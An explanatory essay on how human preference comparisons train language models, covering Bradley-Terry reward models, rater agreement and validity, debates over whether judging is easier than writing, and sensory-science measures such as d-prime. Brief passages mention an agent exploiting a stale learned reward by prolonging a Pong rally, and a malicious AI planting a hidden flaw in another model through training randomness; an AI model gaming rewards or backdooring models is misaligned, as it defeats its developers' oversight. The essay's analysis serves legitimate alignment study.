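# When judging a response is easier than writing one for human raters

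## How human comparisons are used to train language models

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. After this stage, it can finish a sentence but does not reliably answer a question. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant, and much of this training has depended on two kinds of human work. In a demonstration, a person writes a response for the model to imitate. In a comparison, a person reads two responses to the same prompt, usually both generated by a model, and picks the better one. People paid to make these choices are called raters or annotators.

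Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human comparisons to train language models, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert says a core intuition behind the method is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

### One prompt and two responses

In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert gives two commercial models the same prompt: "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." Response A is a neatly rhymed poem about a fish who stays hopeful despite her small bowl. Response B rhymes only occasionally and gets its optimism from the joke that every lap of the bowl feels new to a fish with three seconds of memory. Neither poem is correct or incorrect. In training, both responses would normally come from the developer's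 own model.

The classic procedure has three steps, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. In the first step, people write demonstrations, such as a poem about a goldfish, a recipe or a summary, and training makes the model more likely to produce each next word of what they wrote. After this, the model responds to requests with answers in roughly the right form.

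Next the model generates poems A and B, and a rater chooses between them. If the rater picks A, the developers store the prompt with A marked as chosen and B as rejected. They often also ask how strong the preference was. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's chat model of the same name, reports that Meta's raters had to pick one response and then label it significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". The developers use many such records to train a second model, the reward model. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that gives a single score for a prompt and response. Training raises A's score relative to B's.

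The rater has no part in the last step. The language model writes new goldfish poems, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring poems more likely. One choice between two poems can therefore influence many that nobody reads. However, the reward model only approximates what raters want, and its scores are least reliable on responses unlike those in its training data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) saw this problem when they tried an early version of the method on video games and simulated robots. In one test, with a program standing in for the rater, they gathered every comparison at the start of training. Their agent for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept the same rally going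 indefinitely. Developers therefore ask raters to compare new responses as the model changes, which Meta did in weekly batches.

### From choices to scores

To train a reward model, developers need a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If rA and rB are the scores of the two responses, the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

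If response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the probability that a rater chooses A is 1/(1 + exp(-0.8)), or about 69%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%, and a score is meaningful only relative to another score. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the difference in points between two players predicting how often one beats the other.

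Developers fit the reward model by using the formula in reverse, to infer scores from raters' choices. For each stored comparison, they take the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice and compute its negative logarithm, which serves as a penalty. They then adjust the reward model to lower the average penalty. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.37 if the rater picks A and 1.17 if the rater picks B. The unexpected choice, B, also leads to an adjustment to the scores that is more than twice as large. Meta altered the calculation to use the strength of each preference. When a rater had called a response significantly better, the two scores had to be further apart before the penalty became small.

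The formula assumes that all responses lie on one underlying scale, so a single number has to account for rhyme, wit, tone, length and truth. This means that if A beats B 69% of the time and B beats a third poem, C, 69% of the time, then A has to beat C 83% of the time. But raters could favour A over B for its rhymes, B over C for its joke and C over A because it is short, and then no set of scores would fit their choices. Lambert grants that preferences can be circular in this way and that they have many dimensions, but he still describes the formula as a useful approximation.

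The other assumption is that rater errors are independent, which is easier to miss because it doesn't have to be stated. The fitting procedure adds up the penalties from all the comparisons, which treats each error as unrelated to the others. But many real errors are correlated. A rater who tends to pick the response on the left repeats the same error, and a whole team may favor long answers. More comparisons from these raters make the reward model more confident but no more accurate.

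The formula also has a smaller flaw when one response is much better than the other. It predicts almost no mistakes, but real people sometimes press the wrong button however easy the comparison is. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. That assumption lowers the 69% in the example to 67% and caps the probability at 95%, however large the gap in scores.

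### Why developers turned to comparisons

The 2017 paper made the original case for comparisons with an example from robotics rather than writing. It addressed tasks where "we can only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it", such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's. A person cannot easily show such a robot what to do, but can watch two clips of it and say which looks closer to the goal. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair. With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well on most tasks as robots trained on the true score. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour.

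These results show that comparisons can provide enough information to train on, but they do not compare judging with demonstrating. The paper's remarks about ease are about comparing two clips versus scoring one. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined both kinds of feedback, using demonstrations from the outset and adding comparisons while the agent trained.

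With text, almost any rater can write a poem about a goldfish, but may lack the skill to write a good one. Meta's researchers made this case in 2023. Many of them had at first preferred demonstrations, which carry more information per item, but they stopped after collecting 27,540 and gathered about 1.4 million comparisons, some fifty for every demonstration. One reason was a check of 180 examples, in which the model's own responses were often competitive with those people had written. Another was that writers vary in skill, so a model that imitates them learns from their worst work as well as their best, and it cannot surpass the most skilled of them. The researchers argued that raters can still give "valuable feedback when comparing two answers, beyond their own writing competencies", much as people who cannot paint can appreciate and criticise a painting.

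The check of 180 examples is decent evidence that more demonstrations would have done little to improve that particular model, but it is not evidence that raters can judge responses that are better than what they could write themselves. *Llama 2* argues for this by analogy with art and by citing the success of the finished model. It appropriately hedges, saying that raters are "arguably" less prone to discrepancy when they compare responses.

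### Human comparisons in 2026

In 2022 RLHF was more or less all of post-training, but it is now one of several components. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace the change from InstructGPT's three steps to the recipes of 2026, in which many developers train specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distil them into one model.

Automatic checks have replaced human raters for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. A program compares the solution of a mathematics problem with the known result, or runs code to see whether it works. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a rubric breaks the quality of a response into explicit criteria, an AI judge assesses each one, and the results are combined into a single reward. AI judges also compare responses directly.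 In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model receives two responses and a written principle and chooses the response that better fits the principle. Much of the appeal of AI judges is that they are cheaper. Lambert puts one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and one AI judgement at less than a cent.

When a model judges the responses, human comparisons serve mainly to train that model. NVIDIA's Nemotron models are a well-documented example. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites evidence that generative reward models, which reason in words before they score, handle unfamiliar responses better than Bradley-Terry models do. But its generative reward model was still trained partly on human preferences, from NVIDIA's own collection and from a public website where visitors vote between anonymous models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same kind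 of judge to compare every pair of responses that the model generated for a prompt, which is more comparisons than any team of human raters could make. This autumn, NVIDIA still used RLHF, with newly collected preference data, to train the specialist that teaches chat for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

The people who do this work have also changed. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that by October 2026 recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour to teach and grade models. Some of this work is closer to demonstration than to comparison. In a Chinese feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a worker describes a project on which several hundred people wrote sample questions, then ideal answers, then long lists of what made each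 answer ideal, spending several hours on each task.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well any of these people judge. Lambert observes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully public human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

With no answer key for goldfish poems, developers usually check raters against one another. Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to read too much into it, because two people tossing coins between A and B will agree half the time. Chance-corrected agreement allows for this:

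(observed agreement - chance agreement)/(1 - chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two raters who agree on 73 pairs out of 100, where chance alone would give 50, score 0.46.

Statisticians differ over how to estimate the agreement two raters would reach by chance, and the choice of method can affect the final score more than the ratings do. Suppose two raters sort responses into safe and unsafe, each marks 95% of them safe, and they agree on 92%. Under Cohen's kappa, the best-known measure, chance agreement is 90.5% and the score is 0.16. Under Gwet's AC1, which is meant for lopsided data like this, chance agreement is 9.5% and the score is 0.91. *Llama 2* reports Gwet's statistics for its safety ratings, which range from 0.70 to 0.95 depending on the batch and average 0.92 for responses from Meta's own model. Agreement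 was lower in batches with many unsafe responses, so the high average is probably due partly to how rarely that model produced them.

Percentage agreement can also measure how often a reward model agrees with a rater. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the reward model matched the rater's choice 80.7% of the time when the rater had called the chosen response significantly better. When the rater had called the difference negligible or was unsure, the two agreed 54.7% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

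Agreement between raters is a measure of reliability, which is how consistently a judgement is repeated by different raters or by the same rater on another day. Validity is how well a judgement reflects the quality it is meant to measure. If raters were asked which of two answers is more accurate and all chose the longer one because of its length, their judgements would be reliable but not valid. Shared false beliefs can have the same effect. The joke in response B relies on the false popular belief that goldfish forget everything within seconds. This hardly matters in a poem, but two raters who share the belief will agree on an answer to a question about fish and both be wrong.

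Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but more bias. Noise lowers reliability and bias lowers validity, and averaging over many raters removes much of the noise but not the bias. The rule seems too generous to human raters, though. In his chapter on preference data, Lambert warns of raters who favor long answers, familiar formatting and flattery, and these preferences are a bias when most raters share them.

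### People as measuring instruments

Food scientists have worked on these problems for decades. Sensory evaluation measures products through people's controlled judgements of taste, smell, look and feel, and it treats those people as instruments to select, calibrate and check. A panel leader tests candidates on samples with known differences and rejects those who cannot tell them apart. The leader then trains the rest on reference samples, such as solutions of known sweetness, until they use the same words and numbers for the same sensations. After training, the leader includes hidden duplicates to see whether a judge repeats a verdict, uses coded cups to conceal the brand, and varies the serving order between judges. The field also has measures of how distinguishable two products are to a given judge, such as d′ (d-prime).

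The analogy between wine tasters and raters of text is weakest on memory. A taster compares each wine with a memory of the previous one, whose aftertaste also affects the comparison. A rater has both responses on the screen and can reread them or look up facts. If an effect appears among wine tasters, it is therefore worth looking for among raters, but its size has to be measured in experiments on text.

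## What the claim that judging is easier means

Experiments on raters can show whether judging is easier than writing only if "easier" has a definite meaning. An early statement of the claim left the meaning open. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training AI systems on human feedback so that the systems could eventually do tasks that people cannot. They assumed that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". They wrote that "easier" could mean requiring less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or could be defined by something like the formal theory of how hard problems are for computers.

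Leike and colleagues also saw that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a tenant asks a model whether her lease allows subletting, and the model answers "yes". To check this, a rater has to answer the question herself, so judging is no easier than answering. Leike and colleagues argued that judging becomes easier again when the model must also explain its answer, because evaluating an explanation is typically easier than producing one. That works for the lease if the explanation cites the relevant clause. But the explanation might leave out a later clause that overrides the first, and the rater would have to read the whole lease to find out.

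### Four meanings of "easier"

People who say that judging is easier than writing may mean that it takes less time, needs less skill, produces fewer errors or leads to more agreement. All four are true of sudoku. Checking a completed grid is quicker than solving one and takes less skill, and people who check the same grid will rarely make mistakes or disagree. But for other tasks, some of the four can be true without the others, and people often mistakenly offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

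Judging can save time without being accurate. Reviewing a medical paper takes far less time than doing the study and writing it up. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major errors of method into each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and the training that some of them received in between made little difference.

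Judging can also take less skill but more time than writing. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. For example, a historian might write a page on medieval trade from memory in half an hour. A careful student who couldn't have written that page could still check it with a good library, but this might take her all day.

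Wei also gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the answer takes about as much work as finding it. A clerk who checks the sum by doing it again needs the same time and skill, but if the two totals match, they are almost certainly right.

Raters can agree perfectly even when their judgements are worthless. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) give the example of two committees that both accept scientific papers based on the number of references.

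### The judging advantage

Time and skill are costs, and accuracy is what they buy, so it makes sense to compare the costs of judging and writing at a fixed level of accuracy:

judging advantage at accuracy a = W/J(a)

W is the time or money it takes to write a response of the required standard, and J(a) is the amount it takes to make a judgement that is right with probability a. An advantage of 10 means that judging takes a tenth as much as writing, and an advantage below 1 means that writing takes less than judging. If the judge and the writer have similar skills, both amounts can be measured in minutes. Otherwise money is a better unit because it accounts for both time and skill. For example, five minutes of an attorney's time at $400 an hour costs about as much as two hours of a writer's time at $17 an hour.

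The ratio of writing time to judging time means little unless the accuracy of the judgment is stated, because a rater can always judge faster by judging worse. Tossing a coin to choose between two responses is right half the time and takes almost no time, so the ratio has no upper limit at 50% accuracy. Suppose a rater has to say which of two summaries is more faithful to a long report, and writing a faithful summary herself would take two hours. If she reads only the summaries, she takes three minutes and is right 65% of the time, which gives a ratio of 40. To be right 95% of the time, she has to read the report, which takes 90 minutes and lowers the ratio to 1.3.

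A high ratio also doesn't mean that judging is easy. If a task takes 1,000 hours to do and 50 hours to judge properly, the ratio is 20, but a rater with ten minutes can't do either. This matters more as models improve. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Leike (2023) said that the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise with AI progress, so he expected RLHF to start failing at some point. His example was a model that writes an entire code base. Reading the code would still be less work than writing it, but people are not good at finding every bug.

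### The case from games, products and jobs

Leike made his fullest argument for the claim in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), when he worked at OpenAI. He wanted people to check the results while AI systems did much of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend. The plan makes sense only if checking the research takes much less work than doing it. He argued that evaluation is easier than generation in a wide range of domains, and gave evidence from five of them.

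One example is formal problems. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but not quick to solve. A standard candidate is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false in a way that makes the whole formula true. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible settings, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula.

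This is the most rigorous of the five meanings and the furthest from what raters do. The conjecture is about how the computation needed for the hardest cases grows as problems get larger, whereas a 300-word response has a fixed length. It also applies only to problems with an exact rule for what counts as a solution, and nobody has such a rule for a good summary.

Leike next argues that any sport or game worth watching must be easy to judge and hard to play well. Spectators would be bored if most of them could not tell who was ahead, and a contest would be pointless if anyone could play like a champion. That seems right, but the rules give spectators a lot of help. Football's rules define winning as something people can count, so a scoreboard can show who is ahead. Judging a single move can be harder, and Leike concedes that evaluating a chess position well can be difficult.

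Consumer products are closer to chat responses. It is much easier to compare two smartphones than to build a better one, and buyers can judge even vague qualities, such as how nice a phone is to hold. Leike also gives a counterexample: nutritional supplements often lack the benefits or the amount of active ingredient that their makers claim, and some contain unhealthy contaminants. Buyers would need a laboratory to find out, so the market is full of bad products. A chat response can resemble both products, because any reader can judge its tone but most can't check whether a dosage it gives is correct.

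His economic argument about jobs is that no company could spend as much effort evaluating its employees as they spend working. If evaluation that took less effort were useless, promotions and firings would be more or less random, and companies that skipped it would outcompete those that didn't. This is decent evidence that managers learn something useful from evaluating employees. However, a manager sees an employee's results over months or years, including whether the customers came back, while a rater sees a response once, before anyone has acted on it.

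### Whether agreement shows that reviewers are right

The fifth domain is academic research. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write. Four reviews of three hours each take 12 hours, so judging takes about an eightieth as long as writing. Yet independent committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on which papers deserved a talk or other special prominence 94% of the time. He calls this "an incredibly high agreement rate" and notes that it is much higher than the 70–80% agreement between OpenAI's own raters.

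The figures come from an experiment that Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. As organisers of the 2021 conference, they duplicated a tenth of the submissions and sent the two copies to separate committees, without telling either. Of the 882 papers still under consideration when the first reviews came out, the committees disagreed on 203, or 23%.

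Much of the 77% agreement could have come from chance. Each committee turned down more than three quarters of the papers, so two committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would agree about 65% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement is about 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each committee turned down about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 77% also includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after the first reviews. Without them, the committees agreed 73% of the time.

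The 94% agreement is hardly evidence, because two committees that each chose 3% of the papers at random would also agree on about 94% of them. One committee picked 29 papers for special prominence, the other picked 25, and only 3 were on both lists. Nearly all the agreement is about papers that neither committee picked.

Correcting for chance also reverses the comparison with OpenAI's raters, if those raters were choosing between two responses. Chance agreement would then be 50%, so their 70–80% agreement becomes 0.4–0.6 after correction, higher than the committees' 0.34.

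The result for peer review seems stable. When Cortes and Lawrence ran the original experiment in 2014, the committees disagreed about 26% of 166 papers. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public scores from another conference, ICLR, to simulate second committees for 2017 to 2025, and estimated 20–25% disagreement with no robust trend. This estimate may be slightly too low, because the same method underestimated disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment.

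All of these figures measure reliability, but Leike wants to know about validity, which is whether reviewers can tell good research from bad. If every paper has a right decision, one committee is wrong whenever two disagree, so 23% disagreement implies an average error rate of at least 11.5%. The error rate could be much higher, because two committees can agree and both be wrong. Even unanimity within a committee is weak evidence that its decision is right. For 24 papers in the 2021 experiment, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

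Checking whether reviewers are right requires an outside measure of quality. Cortes and Lawrence used how often each paper had been cited seven years later. Among the papers accepted in 2014, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

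Citations are a crude measure of quality, and accepted papers differ less in their scores than submissions as a whole, which weakens any correlation between scores and citations. Cortes and Lawrence also estimate that about half of the variation in scores reflected opinions particular to one reviewer. When two reviewers differ in taste, it is hard to call either mistaken. I therefore read Leike's example as showing that judging a paper takes far less time than producing it, but that the judgments have modest and mostly unknown accuracy. Twelve hours of reviewing provide some information about 1,000 hours of work, probably enough to screen out weak papers.

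### Problems that people choose because they are easy to check

Leike lists exceptions to his principle. You can write your signature in a second, but a stranger will struggle to tell whether it is forged. A computer can easily hash a picture of a dog, which means scrambling it into a string of data, but it is very hard to tell from the string that the picture showed a dog. When he mentioned signatures in his 2023 talk, someone in the audience pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since anyone can verify one but only the holder of a secret key can produce it.

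In these cases, whether judging is easier than writing depends on who holds the private information. Ordinary writing has a mild version of this problem, because the writer of an answer knows which facts she looked up and which she guessed, while a rater sees both stated with the same confidence.

Two more exceptions involve work that may be deliberately misleading. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in another model by controlling only the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. Leike also asks whether judging code is still easier than writing it when the judge can't safely run it. He thinks rewriting the code from scratch could take less work than finding a hidden flaw by reading it.

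John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has a more general objection. He thinks the intuition that checking is easier comes from looking at problems in NP, which by definition have solutions that are easy to check. If P and NP differ, some of those problems are harder to solve than to check, but that isn't evidence that checking is easier for problems outside NP.

His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. This is easy, since the program can just print "hello" and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts, so verifying an answer is impossible in general.

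One can reply that the example gives the two sides different jobs, because the writer picks a convenient program while the judge must handle any program. If both have to answer the same question about the same program, the judge cannot be worse off for having seen a proposed answer, since she can ignore it and work out her own. This defends the P and NP analogy well, but it does not help much with open-ended writing. A rater who ignores the two poems she was given and writes a good one herself still doesn't know which of the two is better.

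Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper on comparisons, answered that most people's intuition comes from everyday experience and has little to do with P and NP. He gave three examples: reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort the fraud took, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. These examples are relevant because they are situations in which people delegate work.

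He also thinks the halting example depends on borderline cases. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a twelve-inch pile, but deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments. In practice, you would ask for a taller pile. Likewise, if someone hands you a program and you can't tell whether it halts, you can ask for one where it is obvious.

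This reply is strong for an employer or a customer, who can refuse work that is hard to judge. It is weaker for the raters who supply comparisons. Meta's raters, for example, had to pick one of the two responses even when both were borderline.

Wentworth replies that everyday products seem easy to judge because buyers check only some of their qualities. Anyone can confirm that a chair is comfortable, but he has often sat at a desk until his neck was sore, and only then worked out that the chair, desk and screen were holding it at an awkward angle. He similarly argues that peer review is easier than writing a paper only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. Christiano accepts that reviewers miss things, but thinks that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a flaw.

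He adds that people can usually confirm a flaw once someone has pointed it out, even if they would never have found it on their own. Leike relies on this too, and hopes AI assistants will report possible bugs for people to check. But confirming the reported bugs does not show that there are no others.

Recent evidence from peer review partly supports both sides. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked the reference lists of published papers for entries that cite nonexistent works or list substantially wrong authors. Roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two references that a language model had probably invented. Reviewers had missed these flaws, as Wentworth would expect, although they were very cheap to confirm, as Christiano would expect. In one scan of a whole conference, the automated check cost about four cents a paper.

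Leike never claimed that his examples settled whether alignment research, the work he most wanted people to judge, is easier to judge than to do. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), written after he moved to Anthropic, he is more optimistic about alignment overall but reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which he says include automated alignment research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues define fuzzy tasks as those without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed. If they are right about the flaws, adding more judges will not help much.

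### What makes a response easy to check

Rather than ask whether judging is easier in general, Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify. He is mainly interested in which tasks AI can learn, and his "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The same list is useful for human raters. Take an ordinary request, for a three-day plan for visiting Lisbon with a toddler:

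| Property | How the Lisbon plan does |
|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | True of museum opening hours, but not of whether the days are too full |
| Fast: checking takes a few seconds | A rater sees the layout at once, needs minutes to look up the opening hours, and would have to take the trip to see whether the plan works |
| Scalable: many solutions can go through the check at once | A program could check the hours in thousands of plans, but a person reads one plan at a time |
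| Low noise: the result closely tracks quality | A rater who skips the look-ups may favour whichever plan sounds better informed |
| Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions | A reward model will score every plan, whether or not the small differences mean anything |

Some parts of the plan pass these tests easily, but the plan as a whole fails most of them. This is typical of chat responses, so a single estimate of how much easier it is to judge a response than to write one hides a lot of variation. Judging is much easier than writing for layout, less so for opening hours, and perhaps no easier for whether a tired two-year-old will tolerate the second museum.

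Wei also notes that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to check an answer to a competition mathematics problem, and a good set of test cases makes it trivial to check solutions to many coding problems. For the Lisbon plan, someone could compile the opening hours once and raters could use the list for every plan, though they would still have to judge for themselves whether the days are too full. The time spent compiling the list should be included when calculating the judging advantage, but the time per plan shrinks as the number of plans grows.

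### Rewards that are simpler than policies

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal version of the claim, about models instead of people. Developers can adjust a language model directly on people's comparisons, making chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Training with a reward model usually works better, which is puzzling because the reward model learns from those same comparisons and so cannot add any information about what people prefer.

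The puzzle is sharper than it sounds, because any language model can double as a reward model. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it, added up word by word:

r(response) = log p(word 1) + log p(word 2, given word 1) + ...

With these scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, direct training is another way of fitting a reward model. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same language model if the separate reward model can express exactly the same set of scores and the optimisation is perfect.

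In practice, the indirect route did better. The researchers trained models to summarise posts, using the same comparisons, starting model and optimisation method for both routes. For the indirect route, they had the language model write 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, the indirect route won by 10 to 12 percentage points, and this margin stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of data. Nearly tripling the number of posts barely changed the result, which counts against the idea that the extra practice explains the advantage.

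Their preferred explanation is that the reward is simpler than the policy, the rule by which a model chooses each next word. In their maze example, you can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, but to walk the maze you need to know which way to turn at every junction. If simpler rules take fewer examples to learn, a reward model can learn to recognize a good summary from fewer examples than a model would need to learn to write one. Reinforcement learning then searches only among the policies that score well on that simple reward.

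Swamy and colleagues tested this by removing the difference in difficulty. When the summaries were only two words long, writing became about as simple as judging, and the indirect route gained about one percentage point at most. In another test they made judging harder by scoring each summary with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words it shares, in order, with a summary that a person had written. Judging by that standard requires knowing the person's summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it out. The indirect route gained nothing in this test. The experiments were few and covered one kind of task, and GPT-4o supplied all the preferences for the two-word summaries, but the advantage shrank to little or nothing in both cases where it should if the explanation is right.

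The result is about how many examples a model needs to learn from judgements that someone has already made. It does not measure how long those judgements took, how much skill they required or how often they were right. The ROUGE-L test does resemble one case with human raters, the tenant's question about her lease, because a rater who knows enough to judge the answer could have given it. But a reward can be simple to learn without being good. For example, a bias towards long answers that raters share would be very simple to learn.

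## The smallest difference a judge can detect

Raters pick the better response more often when the two responses differ more in quality. Almost anyone can tell a good poem from a garbled one, but the same reader may be close to guessing when comparing two competent poems. Since the nineteenth century, psychologists have studied how performance falls as items become more alike, first with weights and later with lights, sounds and food. Their methods produce a number for how well a judge can tell two items apart, and this measure can be used for wine tasters as well as people who rate text.

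### Thresholds

The just noticeable difference is the smallest difference that a judge detects at an agreed rate. *Worksheets for Sensory Difference Testing* (Hosom, 2021) sets that rate at 75% correct in a choice between two items, halfway between chance and a perfect score. Accuracy changes gradually around that point. A judge who is right 60% of the time on a smaller difference still perceives something, even if she feels that she is guessing.

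Weber's law holds that the just noticeable difference is a roughly constant fraction of the starting amount. Someone who can barely notice 2 grams added to 100 will need about 4 grams added to 200 to notice a change. The law works fairly well for many sensations but fails for very faint ones. If text length works the same way, a reader who can barely notice 20 extra words in a 100-word answer will miss them in a 1,000-word answer. Qualities such as clarity have no unit like grams or words, so researchers need a measure based only on the judge's choices.

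### Thurstone's model

In 1927, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time a person meets it. *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* (Wichchukit and O'Mahony, 2010) gives the reasons this happens with food: saliva dilutes each mouthful by a different amount, the tongue adapts, the memory of the previous sample is imprecise, and two samples of one product may not be identical. A rater's impression of a text presumably varies too, depending on her attention and which sentence she dwells on.

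Suppose response A is clearer than response B. In the model, the impressions that A makes follow a bell curve with mean μA, and those that B makes follow a bell curve with mean μB. Both curves have the same standard deviation, σ. The distance between the means, in units of that variability, is d′ (d-prime):

d′ = (μA - μB)/σ

The rater picks whichever response seems clearer at the time, so she is right when A's impression happens to exceed B's. The difference between the two impressions also follows a bell curve, with mean μA - μB. If the impressions vary independently, their variances add up to 2σ², so the difference has a standard deviation of σ√2. The probability that it is above zero is therefore

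P(correct) = Φ((μA - μB)/(σ√2)) = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A d′ of 0 gives 50%. Wichchukit and O'Mahony list the values above that: a d′ of 1 gives 76% correct, 1.5 gives 86%, 2 gives 92% and 3 gives 98%. They suggest treating a d′ of 1 as the threshold, which is close to Hosom's 75%. *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (2025) describes a d′ between 0.5 and 1 as a small difference that not everyone will detect consistently, and one between 1 and 2 as moderate.

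The formula is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model that developers use to train reward models, and *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) treats the two as one family. Thurstone's version uses the bell curve to turn the difference between two scores into a probability, while Bradley and Terry's uses the logistic curve. The curves are similar enough to convert between the two scales, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to a gap of about 1.15 between reward scores. The responses that scored 1.2 and 0.4, of which raters choose the first 69% of the time, have a d′ of about 0.7, which is below the threshold.

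Because d′ is a ratio, it can be low either when the responses hardly differ or when the rater's impressions vary so much that they hide a large difference. A single value of d′ is not enough to determine which is the case.

### Why researchers force a choice

Showing people two items and asking whether they differ works badly for small differences, as Wichchukit and O'Mahony explain. Each judge has her own threshold for how different two things must seem before she calls them different, and this threshold varies between judges and from day to day. Two judges who taste equally well can therefore give different answers. The option "negligibly better/unsure" that Meta offered its raters has the same problem, since one rater's "unsure" may be another's "slightly better".

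Asking about one item at a time has a similar flaw. Imagine a judge who tastes samples of oil and has to say which are rancid. She correctly reports 68% of the rancid samples, but also calls 30% of the fresh ones rancid. If she became keener to report rancidity, both rates would rise, perhaps to 84% and 50%. She would catch more bad oil without having a better palate. One can correct for this by converting both rates to positions on the bell curve and subtracting:

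d′ = z(correct reports) - z(false alarms)

This gives 0.99 for both judges, from 0.47 + 0.52 for the cautious one and 0.99 + 0 for the keen one. A forced choice avoids most of the problem. The judge knows that one sample is more rancid and only has to say which, so it doesn't matter how rancid a sample must be before she would complain.

### The odd one and the strongest

Food companies often want to know whether customers will notice a change to a product, but don't know which quality might seem different. A new oven, for example, could alter a biscuit's sweetness, smell or crunch. Companies can use the triangle test, in which a judge receives three samples, two of one product and one of the other, and picks the odd one out. The three-way forced choice uses the same kind of set, but the researcher names an attribute and asks, for example, which biscuit is the sweetest. A judge who guesses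 is right a third of the time in both tests.

Judges who seemed unable to find the odd sample could often pick the strongest one from the same products. Sensory scientists called this the "paradox of discriminatory nondiscriminators", since one would expect the same people to do equally well on both tasks. The Dutch psychologist Jan Frijters resolved it. His *Obituary* (2022) explains that choosing the strongest is easier because the judge already knows in which direction the target differs.

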